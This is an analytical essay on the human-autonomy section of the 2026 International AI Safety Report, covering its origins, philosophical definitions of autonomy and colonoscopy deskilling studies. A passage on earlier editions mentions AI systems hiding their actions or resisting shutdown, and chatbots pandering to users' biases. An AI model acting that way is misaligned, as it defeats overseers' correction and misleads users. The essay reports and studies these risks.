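# Human autonomy in the 2026 International AI Safety Report: overreliance, loss of skill and emotional dependence

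## The report and how human autonomy became one of its systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report* is a periodic review, written for governments, of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems such as ChatGPT that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Section 2.3.2 of the second edition, published in February 2026, covers risks to human autonomy, which is roughly a person's capacity to set their own goals and act on them. The section discusses people who lose skills because an AI tool now does the work, accept AI outputs they should have checked, or become emotionally dependent on chatbots. It also discusses how AI affects the information from which people form their views.

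Earlier editions of the International AI Safety Report had no section on human autonomy. The 2026 edition, which deliberately covered fewer topics, included it as one of only two systemic risks, alongside the effects of AI on jobs. How it came to be included is only partly documented, and the rest is guesswork.

### Who writes the report

The report began in November 2023, when governments at the AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park, agreed to support a shared assessment of the science. An interim version came out in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, before a third summit in Paris. The 2026 edition preceded a summit in India. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and founder of the research institute Mila, has chaired every version.

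Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, led a writing team of more than 30 for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The organisations are the EU, the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that does economic research. The draft also went to senior advisers, including Daron Acemoglu, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

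The panel of nominees gives only technical feedback, and the writing team has full discretion over the content. Section 2.3.2 therefore presents the writing team's reading of the literature, which many people have checked but which the governments that nominated the panel have not agreed to. The 2026 edition lists China, India and the United Kingdom among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States, which had a nominee on the panel for both earlier versions. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies behind the most widely used chatbots could comment on a section about how chatbots affect people. Their comments do not appear in the report.

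The report makes no policy recommendations, but each section on a risk ends by describing "challenges for policymakers". The challenge underlying all the others is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so governments risk entrenching measures that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The 2026 edition draws on research published before December 2025.

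Risks fall into three groups. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, through scams, cyberattacks or weapons development. Malfunctions are failures of the systems themselves, from invented facts to hypothetical scenarios in which nobody can bring an AI system back under control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Nobody has to intend harm and no system has to break. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term differently, for the danger that particular models will cause harm on a large scale.)

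The third group looks like the natural home for harm from everyday use. For two years, though, the report's writers put such harm elsewhere.

### Reliance on AI in the earlier editions

The interim version of May 2024 treats reliance on AI as a problem of product quality. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, warned that confusion about what a system can do leads to "unrealistic expectations and overreliance", and that harm follows if the system falls short. The main example is legal work. OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, and some lawyers took this as a reason to use it in their work. Under other test conditions, the model ranked substantially lower. Lawyers who relied on it got inaccurate citations and faced severe professional consequences.

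On this account, the problem is that people trust the tool more than its performance warrants. More honest advertising, better testing and a better tool would all help. The later concern with autonomy is different, because even a tool that never erred could leave its users out of practice.

The interim version mentions reliance in two more places. In discussing loss of control, it describes human over-reliance on AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) as something that would make oversight harder. Elsewhere, in a list of technical factors that contribute to many risks, Bengio describes chatbots that learn to pander to users' biases, because developers train them on people's ratings and what users approve of isn't always what benefits them. The systemic risks it covers are labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy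 and copyright. The chapter on risks discusses autonomy only in relation to machines.

The first full edition kept the same six. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, also kept the argument about product quality, now under the heading of reliability. The argument is that misconceptions about a system and weak guardrails lead people to over-rely on it and use it for tasks it cannot do. One example is a 2022 study in which programmers who used AI unknowingly wrote code with more security flaws, although models had improved a good deal by the time the edition appeared. On this view, governments that wanted to combat over-reliance would have to find out how well the public understands AI and then improve that understanding.

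The section on loss of control covers "passive" as well as "active" scenarios. Most discussion of the subject concerns active scenarios, in which an AI system works against the people supervising it, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In a passive scenario, the system does not work against anyone, but people hand over important decisions to it and oversight fails. Bengio described two ways this can happen. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check properly, or people may be able to check them but stop doing so because they trust the system strongly and nobody requires them to look.

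Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system that proposes a ruling on each claim. At first an official reads every file. The proposals are nearly always sound, so the official finds few problems, and the backlog grows. The official starts to read only some files, and later none, which no rule forbids. After some years, although the system has never resisted anyone, the office can no longer explain its rulings, and the staff who could once judge claims themselves have left or are out of practice.

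Bengio treated this as more than a thought experiment partly because of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Researchers have reported many cases of people complacently following a machine's recommendation. Competition may also lead a company or government to delegate more than it otherwise would, in order to keep up with a rival. The rest of the section is mostly about active scenarios, which are more commonly discussed. Bengio mentioned passive scenarios again briefly, noting that nobody has worked out in detail how either kind would lead to catastrophe. The discussion of evidence gaps adds that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study".

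The January 2025 edition therefore already included automation bias, one of the main psychological mechanisms in the later autonomy section, but linked it to a different harm. Under passive loss of control, the concern is that automation bias may lead society to lose control of important systems. In the 2026 section, the harm is that it weakens the judgement of the person using the tool, whether or not this has wider consequences.

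The 2025 edition gave even less space to emotional attachment. Its section on the manipulation of public opinion mentioned research on AI agents that might sway people by "creating and exploiting users' emotional dependence", alongside agents that feed people's anger or threaten to expose their secrets. Because this passage treats dependence as a way to manipulate people, it does not cover a lonely person who grows attached to a companion app that works as its maker designed it. No other section of that edition deals with such apps.

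Nine months later, in October 2025, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short supplement published between full editions, included two paragraphs on AI companions. These are chatbots designed for emotionally engaging interaction, often in an intimate social role, and some of the services reported tens of millions of active users. The update also had longer passages on biological risk, cyberattacks, labour markets and the monitoring of AI systems. Its stated reason for covering each area was that significant new evidence had emerged since late 2024.

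The evidence on AI companions was mixed. Bengio and colleagues wrote that companions might help with loneliness and depression, but also noted emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm. They called the risks underexplored and thought these probably vary with the user, the use and the design of the software. The supplement mentioned companions neither on its highlights page nor in the summary box that opens its chapter on risks. But the passage's last sentence connected them to "broader challenges around overreliance and inappropriate relationships with AI systems". This appears to be the first time the series treated reliance and attachment as one kind of problem. The 2026 report did so again four months later, under the heading of autonomy.

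### A narrower report with an added risk

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio wrote that the team had narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks" after "extensive consultation". The report defines these as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and traces this focus to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The declaration singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as frontier risks, and separately recognised AI's broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The team wanted to complement bodies that assess those broader effects, such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics that the 2025 edition addressed and the 2026 edition does not.

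Of the six earlier systemic risks, only labour markets still has its own section. The part on systemic risks shrank from about forty pages to twelve, though the comparison is rough because the layout also changed. Seven of the twelve pages are on autonomy.

These reasons explain why topics were dropped, but the report's front matter doesn't explain why human autonomy was added. Neither its page on key developments since the previous edition nor its passage on what is new in this one mentions the autonomy section. Like the other risk sections, the autonomy section has a paragraph headed "Updates" on what has changed since January 2025, although the January 2025 edition had no section on autonomy.

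The report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it leaves out privacy and copyright as matters for a broader kind of assessment. Its inclusion of human autonomy is therefore puzzling. A student who has a chatbot write her essays, or a man who talks to a companion app every night, can do so with a cheap model from a year or two ago.

The text best supports reading "emerging" as meaning poorly understood as well as new. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues justify the focus on emerging risks by saying that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that they concentrate on issues that remain particularly uncertain. Autonomy fits that description, because the research is young and includes few long-term studies. Biased outputs and violations of privacy, by contrast, were among the harms that Bengio had called "already well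 established" in 2025. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the selection, because the same 2025 list included scams and unreliable outputs, and both kept their sections in 2026. Thin evidence alone is also an odd reason to include a risk, since many conceivable harms have thin evidence.

Timing is another reason human autonomy became one of the report's systemic risks, and probably a major one. Companion apps grew quickly during 2025, and by the time of the 2026 edition at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. The October supplement shows that the team was already treating companions as an area with new evidence. Timing explains the material on emotional dependence better than the material on automation bias, which researchers had studied for years in settings such as aviation before chatbots existed.

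One could also see the section as an extension of passive loss of control. Near the end of the section, Bengio and colleagues cite an argument that people with degraded decision-making skills would be worse at overseeing AI systems in critical sectors. If that is right, loss of autonomy contributes to a frontier risk and belongs in a report on frontier AI. But the argument takes up one sentence under "evidence gaps", and they describe society-wide possibilities of this sort as "highly speculative". If it had been their main reason for adding the section, they would surely have put it near the front.

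People may also trust more capable systems more and become more attached to them, so the risk would grow as frontier models improve. This is plausible, but the section contains no argument for it and no comparison of weaker and stronger models.

Prunkl, a philosopher by training, had published on AI and human autonomy before she became a lead writer, so the subject's inclusion is unsurprising. But her background deserves little weight as an explanation, because the published record does not show who proposed the section, or when. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the work on the first edition, advised Bengio during a planning phase from February to July 2025, and Clare and Prunkl appear as lead writers by October. The team of thirty and several rounds of review would also have limited any one person's influence on the final table of contents.

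I infer that the team most likely added autonomy because it saw a fast-growing and poorly understood set of effects on users, and its definition of "emerging" was loose enough to include them. Autonomy's place on a list of two is easily mistaken for a ranking. The writers dropped environmental harm and copyright because they thought other assessments could cover them, so the omission doesn't show that autonomy is the larger problem.

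### The contents of section 2.3.2

The section opens with a box of five key points and a definition of autonomy that draws on philosophy and psychology. The rest has three parts of very unequal length. The first is about competence in making decisions and covers critical thinking, then automation bias. Its evidence includes a clinical study of tumour detection and an experiment on how people correct an AI system's suggestions.

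The second part, on self-regulation and wellbeing, is the longest. It covers emotional dependence on chatbots, with figures that OpenAI published about its own users, and includes a separate box on AI companions. Much of this part is about mental health, although Bengio and colleagues call that a "more indirect" route by which AI affects autonomy. They discuss the possibilities that chatbots may worsen delusions in vulnerable people and that specialist chatbots may help with depression. The third part, on information environments, is a single paragraph. In it, they say that AI makes complex subjects easier to follow, but warn of factual errors and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's views at the expense of accuracy. Deliberate manipulation has its own section in the chapter on malicious use.

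The report then covers possible remedies, gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. Two of the gaps are that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction and little access to data on how people use chatbots. The policy discussion focuses on the difficulty of telling a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change, especially in children.

Many readers will know only the executive summary, which has three sentences on human autonomy and is more confident than the full section. According to the summary, early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, and a small share of companion users show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. The full section describes the research on critical thinking as "nascent" and in need of further supporting studies. Its box on companions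 also reports studies that the summary omits, including some in which chatbots reduced loneliness and others that found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

The forewords suggest that the new section on autonomy was not the main interest of the report's sponsors. Neither Bengio nor Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, mentions autonomy in his foreword. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the 2026 summit, includes it in a list of wider impacts alongside labour markets and concentration of power, which has no section of its own in the 2026 edition.

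### Where the UN panel puts autonomy

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the safety report was supposed to complement, published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five months after the safety report's second edition. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution. The *Preliminary Report* groups its findings into seven domains and places autonomy in the sixth, "Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety". It puts security, systems and the environment together in another domain, and economic effects in a separate one.

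The safety report groups autonomy with the labour market, as something mass deployment does to a society. The UN panel groups it with culture and the protection of children, which makes it a question of how individual lives go. The panel's grouping fits the studies in section 2.3.2 better, because nearly all of them measure individuals, such as what a doctor can detect unaided or how lonely a user feels. Showing that such effects add up to something systemic would take separate evidence. The panel also separates autonomy from the information environment, which Bengio and colleagues treat as one of the things that can damage a person's autonomy. It places information under human rights and democracy, and includes the possible erosion of a "shared reality" among its general findings.

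The overlap on autonomy makes the safety report's scope a little more puzzling, because its writers narrowed it partly to complement the UN panel's work. The overlap may continue, since the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The two groups are not entirely separate, so the overlap doesn't show that each independently decided autonomy deserves a heading. Mila reports that Bengio also co-chaired the UN panel's assessment, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

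## What the report means by autonomy

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions accordingly. They divide it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own, rather than the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

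Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have knee surgery. If the clinic lies to her about the benefits, her choice is less authentic. If she wants the operation but no surgeon will see her, she lacks agency. If she can't follow the explanation because of a high fever, she lacks competence, so she can't properly endorse her reasons or act on them well.

A diagram in section 2.3.2 shows the same structure, in which autonomy consists of authenticity and agency, and competence underpins both. Bengio and colleagues add that psychologists stress a sense of ownership over one's actions, which is not one of the diagram's four terms.

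The report defines autonomy in a single paragraph. The philosophers and psychologists it cites disagree with one another, sometimes in ways that affect whether a given chatbot user counts as autonomous.

### What the cited sources contribute

Philosophers often pair authenticity with competence rather than with agency, as John Christman does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, last revised August 2025). A competent person can think rationally and control herself, and does not systematically deceive herself. Authenticity is harder to define, but on the most influential accounts, a desire is authentic if the person reflects on it and endorses it. An alcoholic who wants a drink but hates wanting it is not autonomous in that respect.

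Critics reply that a person's reflection may be no more her own than her desire, since whoever shaped what she wants may also have shaped how she judges it. Adding another layer of reflection raises the same problem again. Some philosophers, including Christman, therefore also consider how she came to hold the value.

Christman separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from an ideal of full authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Any plausible account has to grant basic autonomy to most adults. Apart from its passages on psychosis, section 2.3.2 is mostly about people who clearly have basic autonomy, so the harm at issue is a partial loss of autonomy. This loss may also be confined to one part of life, as with an addicted smoker who runs the rest of her affairs well.

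The report's idea of agency is closer to the work of Catriona Mackenzie, whose chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014) it cites. Mackenzie splits autonomy into three dimensions with seven conditions in total. *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* (Penczek, 2024) sets these out in detail. Self-determination requires basic liberties and access to worthwhile opportunities. Self-governance requires an authentic identity and the competence to live by it. Self-authorisation requires a person to answer for her reasons, to have attitudes such as self-respect, and to be recognised by others as someone who can run her own life. In her chapter *Relational autonomy*, Mackenzie treats the three dimensions as distinct, although they affect one another.

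Self-determination corresponds roughly to the report's agency, and self-governance to its authenticity and competence. Self-authorisation has no counterpart in the report's definition. This gap matters for AI because a radiologist, for example, may still read scans well but no longer trust her own reading when the software disagrees. She has kept her values, options and skill, but on Mackenzie's account she may have lost some autonomy.

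Bengio and colleagues cite a 2000 collection on relational autonomy, edited by Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, for the basic idea of self-rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because they associated it with a self-sufficient man. Relational theorists kept the concept but rejected the idea that it requires self-sufficiency. Some hold that parents, teachers and friends cause autonomy to develop, and that oppression can stunt it. Others hold that social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a slave lacks it whatever her state of mind. The report's definition uses little of this. The idea returns only in the box on AI companions, which cites another chapter of the same collection for the point that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy.

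The remark about ownership comes from Self-Determination Theory, a psychological theory of motivation and wellbeing. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes autonomy as a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions. Autonomy in this sense depends mainly on why a person acts. A student who finds a subject dull but thinks it worth learning is acting autonomously, while one who works to avoid punishment or shame is being controlled, even if nobody else is shaming her. Having options usually helps, but Ryan and Deci hold that a person with no alternatives can still feel autonomous if she accepts the value of what she is doing. The philosopher Marina Oshana would disagree, because she thinks autonomy requires actual power over the important choices in one's life.

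*Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, which Ryan co-wrote with Calvo, Peters and others, applies this theory to technology. It distinguishes autonomy from independence and from being in control, since a person can depend on something willingly. Its working definition requires that the user feel willing, be free of pressure and compulsion, and not be deceived or deliberately misinformed. The last requirement fits awkwardly with the emphasis on feeling, because a deceived person may still feel willing. By including it, the paper concedes that autonomy depends partly on what has actually happened to someone.

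### Freedom, wellbeing and skill

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Christman distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. Someone who grew up in a cult and now lives alone may be free to do whatever she wants but still lack autonomy, because the cult taught her what to want. Bengio and colleagues use the word "autonomy" more broadly, since their definition of agency includes freedom. If an employer forces its staff to follow an AI system's instructions, it reduces their autonomy in the report's sense even if their values and judgement are unaffected.

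Wellbeing is also separate from autonomy, since people can autonomously ruin their health, although John Stuart Mill counted autonomy among the elements of wellbeing. In Self-Determination Theory, the two are connected empirically. People have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of belonging), and thwarting any of them damages motivation and wellness. Loneliness seems to be a problem of relatedness. If a study finds more loneliness among heavy users of companion apps, that is a bad result, but it doesn't by itself show that these users govern their lives less well.

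The word "competence" causes the most confusion. For Ryan and Deci it is a feeling of mastery, so a person could have it while performing badly. For Bengio and colleagues it is a set of general capacities that a person needs for almost any decision. Particular skills, such as spotting a tumour or doing mental arithmetic, are narrower. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) offers a way to connect such skills to autonomy through the concept of domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within one area of skill or expertise. A doctor who loses diagnostic skill becomes less autonomous as a diagnostician, but her autonomy elsewhere may be unchanged. This claim is more modest than the claim that AI reduces human autonomy in general, and it fits evidence about particular skills much better.

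### Four test cases

A driver who has relied on GPS for ten years might no longer be able to cross her own city without it. She still decides where to go, so her authenticity is intact, but her agency depends on her phone. She can reach more places than before while it works, but fewer when the battery dies. She has lost a skill, though she can still plan and control herself. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions an argument by the philosopher Joel Anderson that technology can be part of the "scaffolding" that enables people to live autonomously, much as the built environment can for disabled people. On that view, the driver has reason to prepare for her phone failing, perhaps by carrying a paper map, but she has not clearly lost any autonomy overall.

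A manager lets an AI system draw up the weekly rota. She knows roughly how it works, has decided that her time is better spent with her staff, and could take the task back next week. Her reliance on the system does not reduce any of the report's components of autonomy, and Calvo and colleagues would call her autonomously dependent. That description would not fit if head office had imposed the system on her, because she would have less agency, or if she had no way to notice a bad rota.

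A harder case is a writer who drafts an essay with a chatbot whose suggestions lean one way. Afterwards her view is slightly closer to the suggestions, as happened to participants in one experiment that the report cites. Her options and her ability to write are unchanged, so if anything has suffered, it is the authenticity of her opinion. She would not report a problem, because the opinion feels like her own.

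But newspapers and friends change people's opinions all the time, often without their noticing, and nobody's values would be authentic if every unnoticed influence disqualified them. The report's definition excludes manipulation and deception, and it is unclear whether either took place here, since perhaps nobody intended the slant. A better test, based on the person's history, is whether the writer would stand by her view if she were told how she had come to it. If she would, the chatbot influenced her much as a good book might. If she would feel that something had been done to her, the opinion was not fully her own. The experiment alone can't settle this, because a measured shift in opinion is compatible with both answers.

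Finally, a man talks to an AI companion every evening. He has thought about it carefully, knows it is software, and concludes that the relationship is good for him. On any theory that relies on reflective endorsement, he is autonomous. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar character, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who gladly wears what her husband likes, moves for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives describes the disagreement. On Frankfurt's influential account, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly, and the wife seems to meet that condition. On "strong substantive" accounts, a preference for subservience can't be autonomous, however sincerely she holds it. Andrea Westlund takes a position in between, that a woman can authentically commit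 herself to norms that subordinate her if she is answerable to others for that commitment.

The parallel is imperfect, since the man isn't subordinating himself to anyone merely by enjoying the conversations. On most of these views he keeps his autonomy, and those who pity him are worried about his wellbeing instead. That could change if he often says that he uses the app more than he would like, which Calvo and colleagues treat as compulsion. It could also change because the report's definition of emotional dependence includes self-deception, which Christman counts as a failure of competence. If the man is deceiving himself, his endorsement is weak evidence of autonomy, because self-deception also affects how he judges his own condition.

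### The step from delegation to lost autonomy

In Section 2.3.2, Bengio and colleagues write that cognitive offloading, or handing mental tasks to a tool or another person, reduces one's cognitive engagement "and therefore ability to act with autonomy". This argument leaves out some steps. Someone who hands over a task thinks less about it. If she does this regularly, she may lose, or never acquire, the ability to do that kind of thinking. If that ability is part of the competence that authenticity and agency depend on, she then becomes less able to form her own judgements and act on them.

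The first step is close to true by definition, and the second is an empirical claim that may hold for some tasks but not others. The last step is false for many abilities. Without these qualifications, the sentence would imply that a shopkeeper who hires an accountant becomes less autonomous.

The shopkeeper also illustrates the main objection. She has limited time and attention, and giving up the bookkeeping lets her run the shop as she wants to. Choosing what not to think about is part of governing one's life, and a person who tried to do everything herself would get little done. The feminist criticism of self-sufficiency supports this, since a person can need others and still govern herself. Buijsman and colleagues, who worry about AI's effects on autonomy, also accept much of this objection. If a programmer partly loses the ability to write code alone but produces better code with an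 assistant, they think the loss may not be a problem. Depending on help with one task often makes a person better able overall to reach her higher-level goals.

A fully autonomous decision to delegate a task to AI may still leave a person unable, some years later, to revise it. To reconsider the decision, she has to notice that the results have become worse or no longer serve what she cares about, and these judgements often draw on the skill she stopped practising. Buijsman and colleagues describe the mechanism in terms of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A skilled person feels doubt when something is wrong. AI systems usually give no clear signal that they are failing, so the user has to rely on her own doubt. As her knowledge and confidence fade, she becomes less likely to override a bad suggestion.

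I think the reply holds for some kinds of delegation but not others, depending on how easily someone who isn't doing the task can spot a failure. The driver knows whether she has arrived, and the manager will hear from her staff if the rota is unfair. But an investor who lets a chatbot weigh up her pension options may not learn for thirty years that the advice was poor, and a voter who lets it weigh up political arguments may never learn. It also matters whether the person could relearn the skill or find someone else who has it. The shopkeeper can't check her accountant's work in detail, but she can ask a second accountant. Buijsman and colleagues similarly call losses of autonomy in decision-making, and in control over one's values, much more problematic than losses in coding or mental arithmetic.

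### The lack of a measure

Bengio and colleagues say that it is hard to measure how AI affects autonomy partly because there is no agreed definition. The four cases show why more data alone would not solve the problem. Psychologists already measure autonomy as a feeling, by asking people about their reasons for acting and placing the answers on a scale from controlled to autonomous. Ryan and Deci report that higher scores predict engagement, learning and wellness across hundreds of studies. Such a questionnaire might well detect compulsive use of a companion app, but it would miss the writer, who feels that her opinion is her own. A test of unaided skill would classify the driver as having lost autonomy, and probably the manager too, if she had become worse at planning rotas.

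A fuller measure of autonomy would need to cover at least what people can do without the tool, what options they have, and whether they would still endorse their views and habits if they knew where these came from. Researchers can test the first fairly directly. The last is the hardest to test, because researchers must tell people about an influence and then ask whether they still endorse the view or habit, and the conversation itself may change their minds.

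Recent proposals are more useful to designers and managers than to people who want to measure autonomy. In 2025, Buijsman and colleagues recommended warnings about likely failures, a clear division of roles between people and AI systems, and training that protects skills. *Asking the right questions*, a paper on AI governance, contains a framework for the responsibilities of the parties involved. Neither proposal is a scale that researchers could use to compare two users or follow one user over several years.

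## Delegated thinking and the loss of skill

Skills are the easiest part of autonomy to test, so the evidence on them is more developed than most. Bengio and colleagues organise it around cognitive offloading, which the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) as using physical action to make a task less mentally demanding. Examples include writing a shopping list and tilting one's head to read a crooked sign. Risko and Gilbert argue that people decide whether to offload partly by judging how well they would manage unaided, and that they can misjudge this.

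Offloading thinking to AI can do harm in three ways. The first is overreliance, often a result of automation bias, in which a person does worse while using the tool because she accepts an output she should have rejected. The second is deskilling, in which she loses an ability she used to have. The third is that she never acquires the ability, because the tool did the work from which she would have learned. For example, an experienced radiologist can lose her skill at spotting tumours, and a trainee may qualify without developing it.

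Each harm needs its own test. Researchers find overreliance by watching people use the tool. To find deskilling, they have to test experienced people without the tool, before and after a period of use. To find out whether learners are failing to develop a skill, they have to compare people who learned with and without AI, testing both groups without it. Much of the confusion about this evidence comes from treating a result on one of these harms as proof of another.

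### The colonoscopy study

Bengio and colleagues' main example of a lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual performance measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied the records of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an Olympus AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres were in a trial in which the date determined whether the tool was on, so the doctors still did many procedures without it. The study compared these unaided procedures with those from the three months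 before the tool arrived. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool's arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they had started using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the data are compatible with a small drop or a very large one. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

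According to Bengio and colleagues, the doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI "had dropped by 6%". The drop was six percentage points: the share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to about 22.4%. That is a relative fall of about 21%, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also calculates. A reader who takes "6%" as the relative fall will think the effect was less than a third of its reported size.

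The word "tumours" may make the finding sound more serious than it is, because adenomas are benign. The doctors found cancer in six patients before the tool arrived and in eight afterwards. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but nothing suggests that the doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

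Bengio and colleagues also write that the drop followed "several months of exposure". But the second period lasted only about three months and began soon after the tool arrived, so some patients in that period saw a doctor who had used AI for a few weeks at most.

The study also involved a tool that only looks for polyps, whereas the safety report is about general-purpose AI. The skill in question was visual search, but Bengio and colleagues cite the study in a passage on critical thinking, where it is relevant only by analogy.

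### Rival explanations for the drop

Deskilling usually means losing a skill through lack of practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey of lung specialists, similarly defines it as the decline of clinical skills when automation reduces independent practice. But the Polish doctors were still practising. They did 648 unaided procedures in the second period, not counting those the researchers excluded, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors with decades of experience surely do not forget what a polyp looks like in that time.

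Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which AI support reduced doctors' eye movements during colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. On this account, the doctors kept their skill but paid less attention. Patients would be no better off, but inattention should be easier to reverse than lost skill.

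The detection rate may also have fallen because of a change in the patients rather than in the doctors' skill. The rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, and nobody knows how many the doctors missed. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres could then take more people from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The later patients who had unaided procedures were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. If the busier doctors hurried, that alone could have lowered the rate.

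In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. That was more than they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Both later rates could be lower simply because the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI partly made up for a decline it had caused. They add that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of such tools, because exposure to AI had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups. The data fit either explanation, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

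The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, which would have helped to test that explanation.

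In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but preferred to call it "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn to others, such as making sure that the camera sees the whole lining of the colon. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

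### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest thing to a replication came out in June 2026, four months after the safety report. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

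The six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was gone, so the tool had no clear effect on them. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, almost none of the gain remained, so these doctors had learned little from using the tool.

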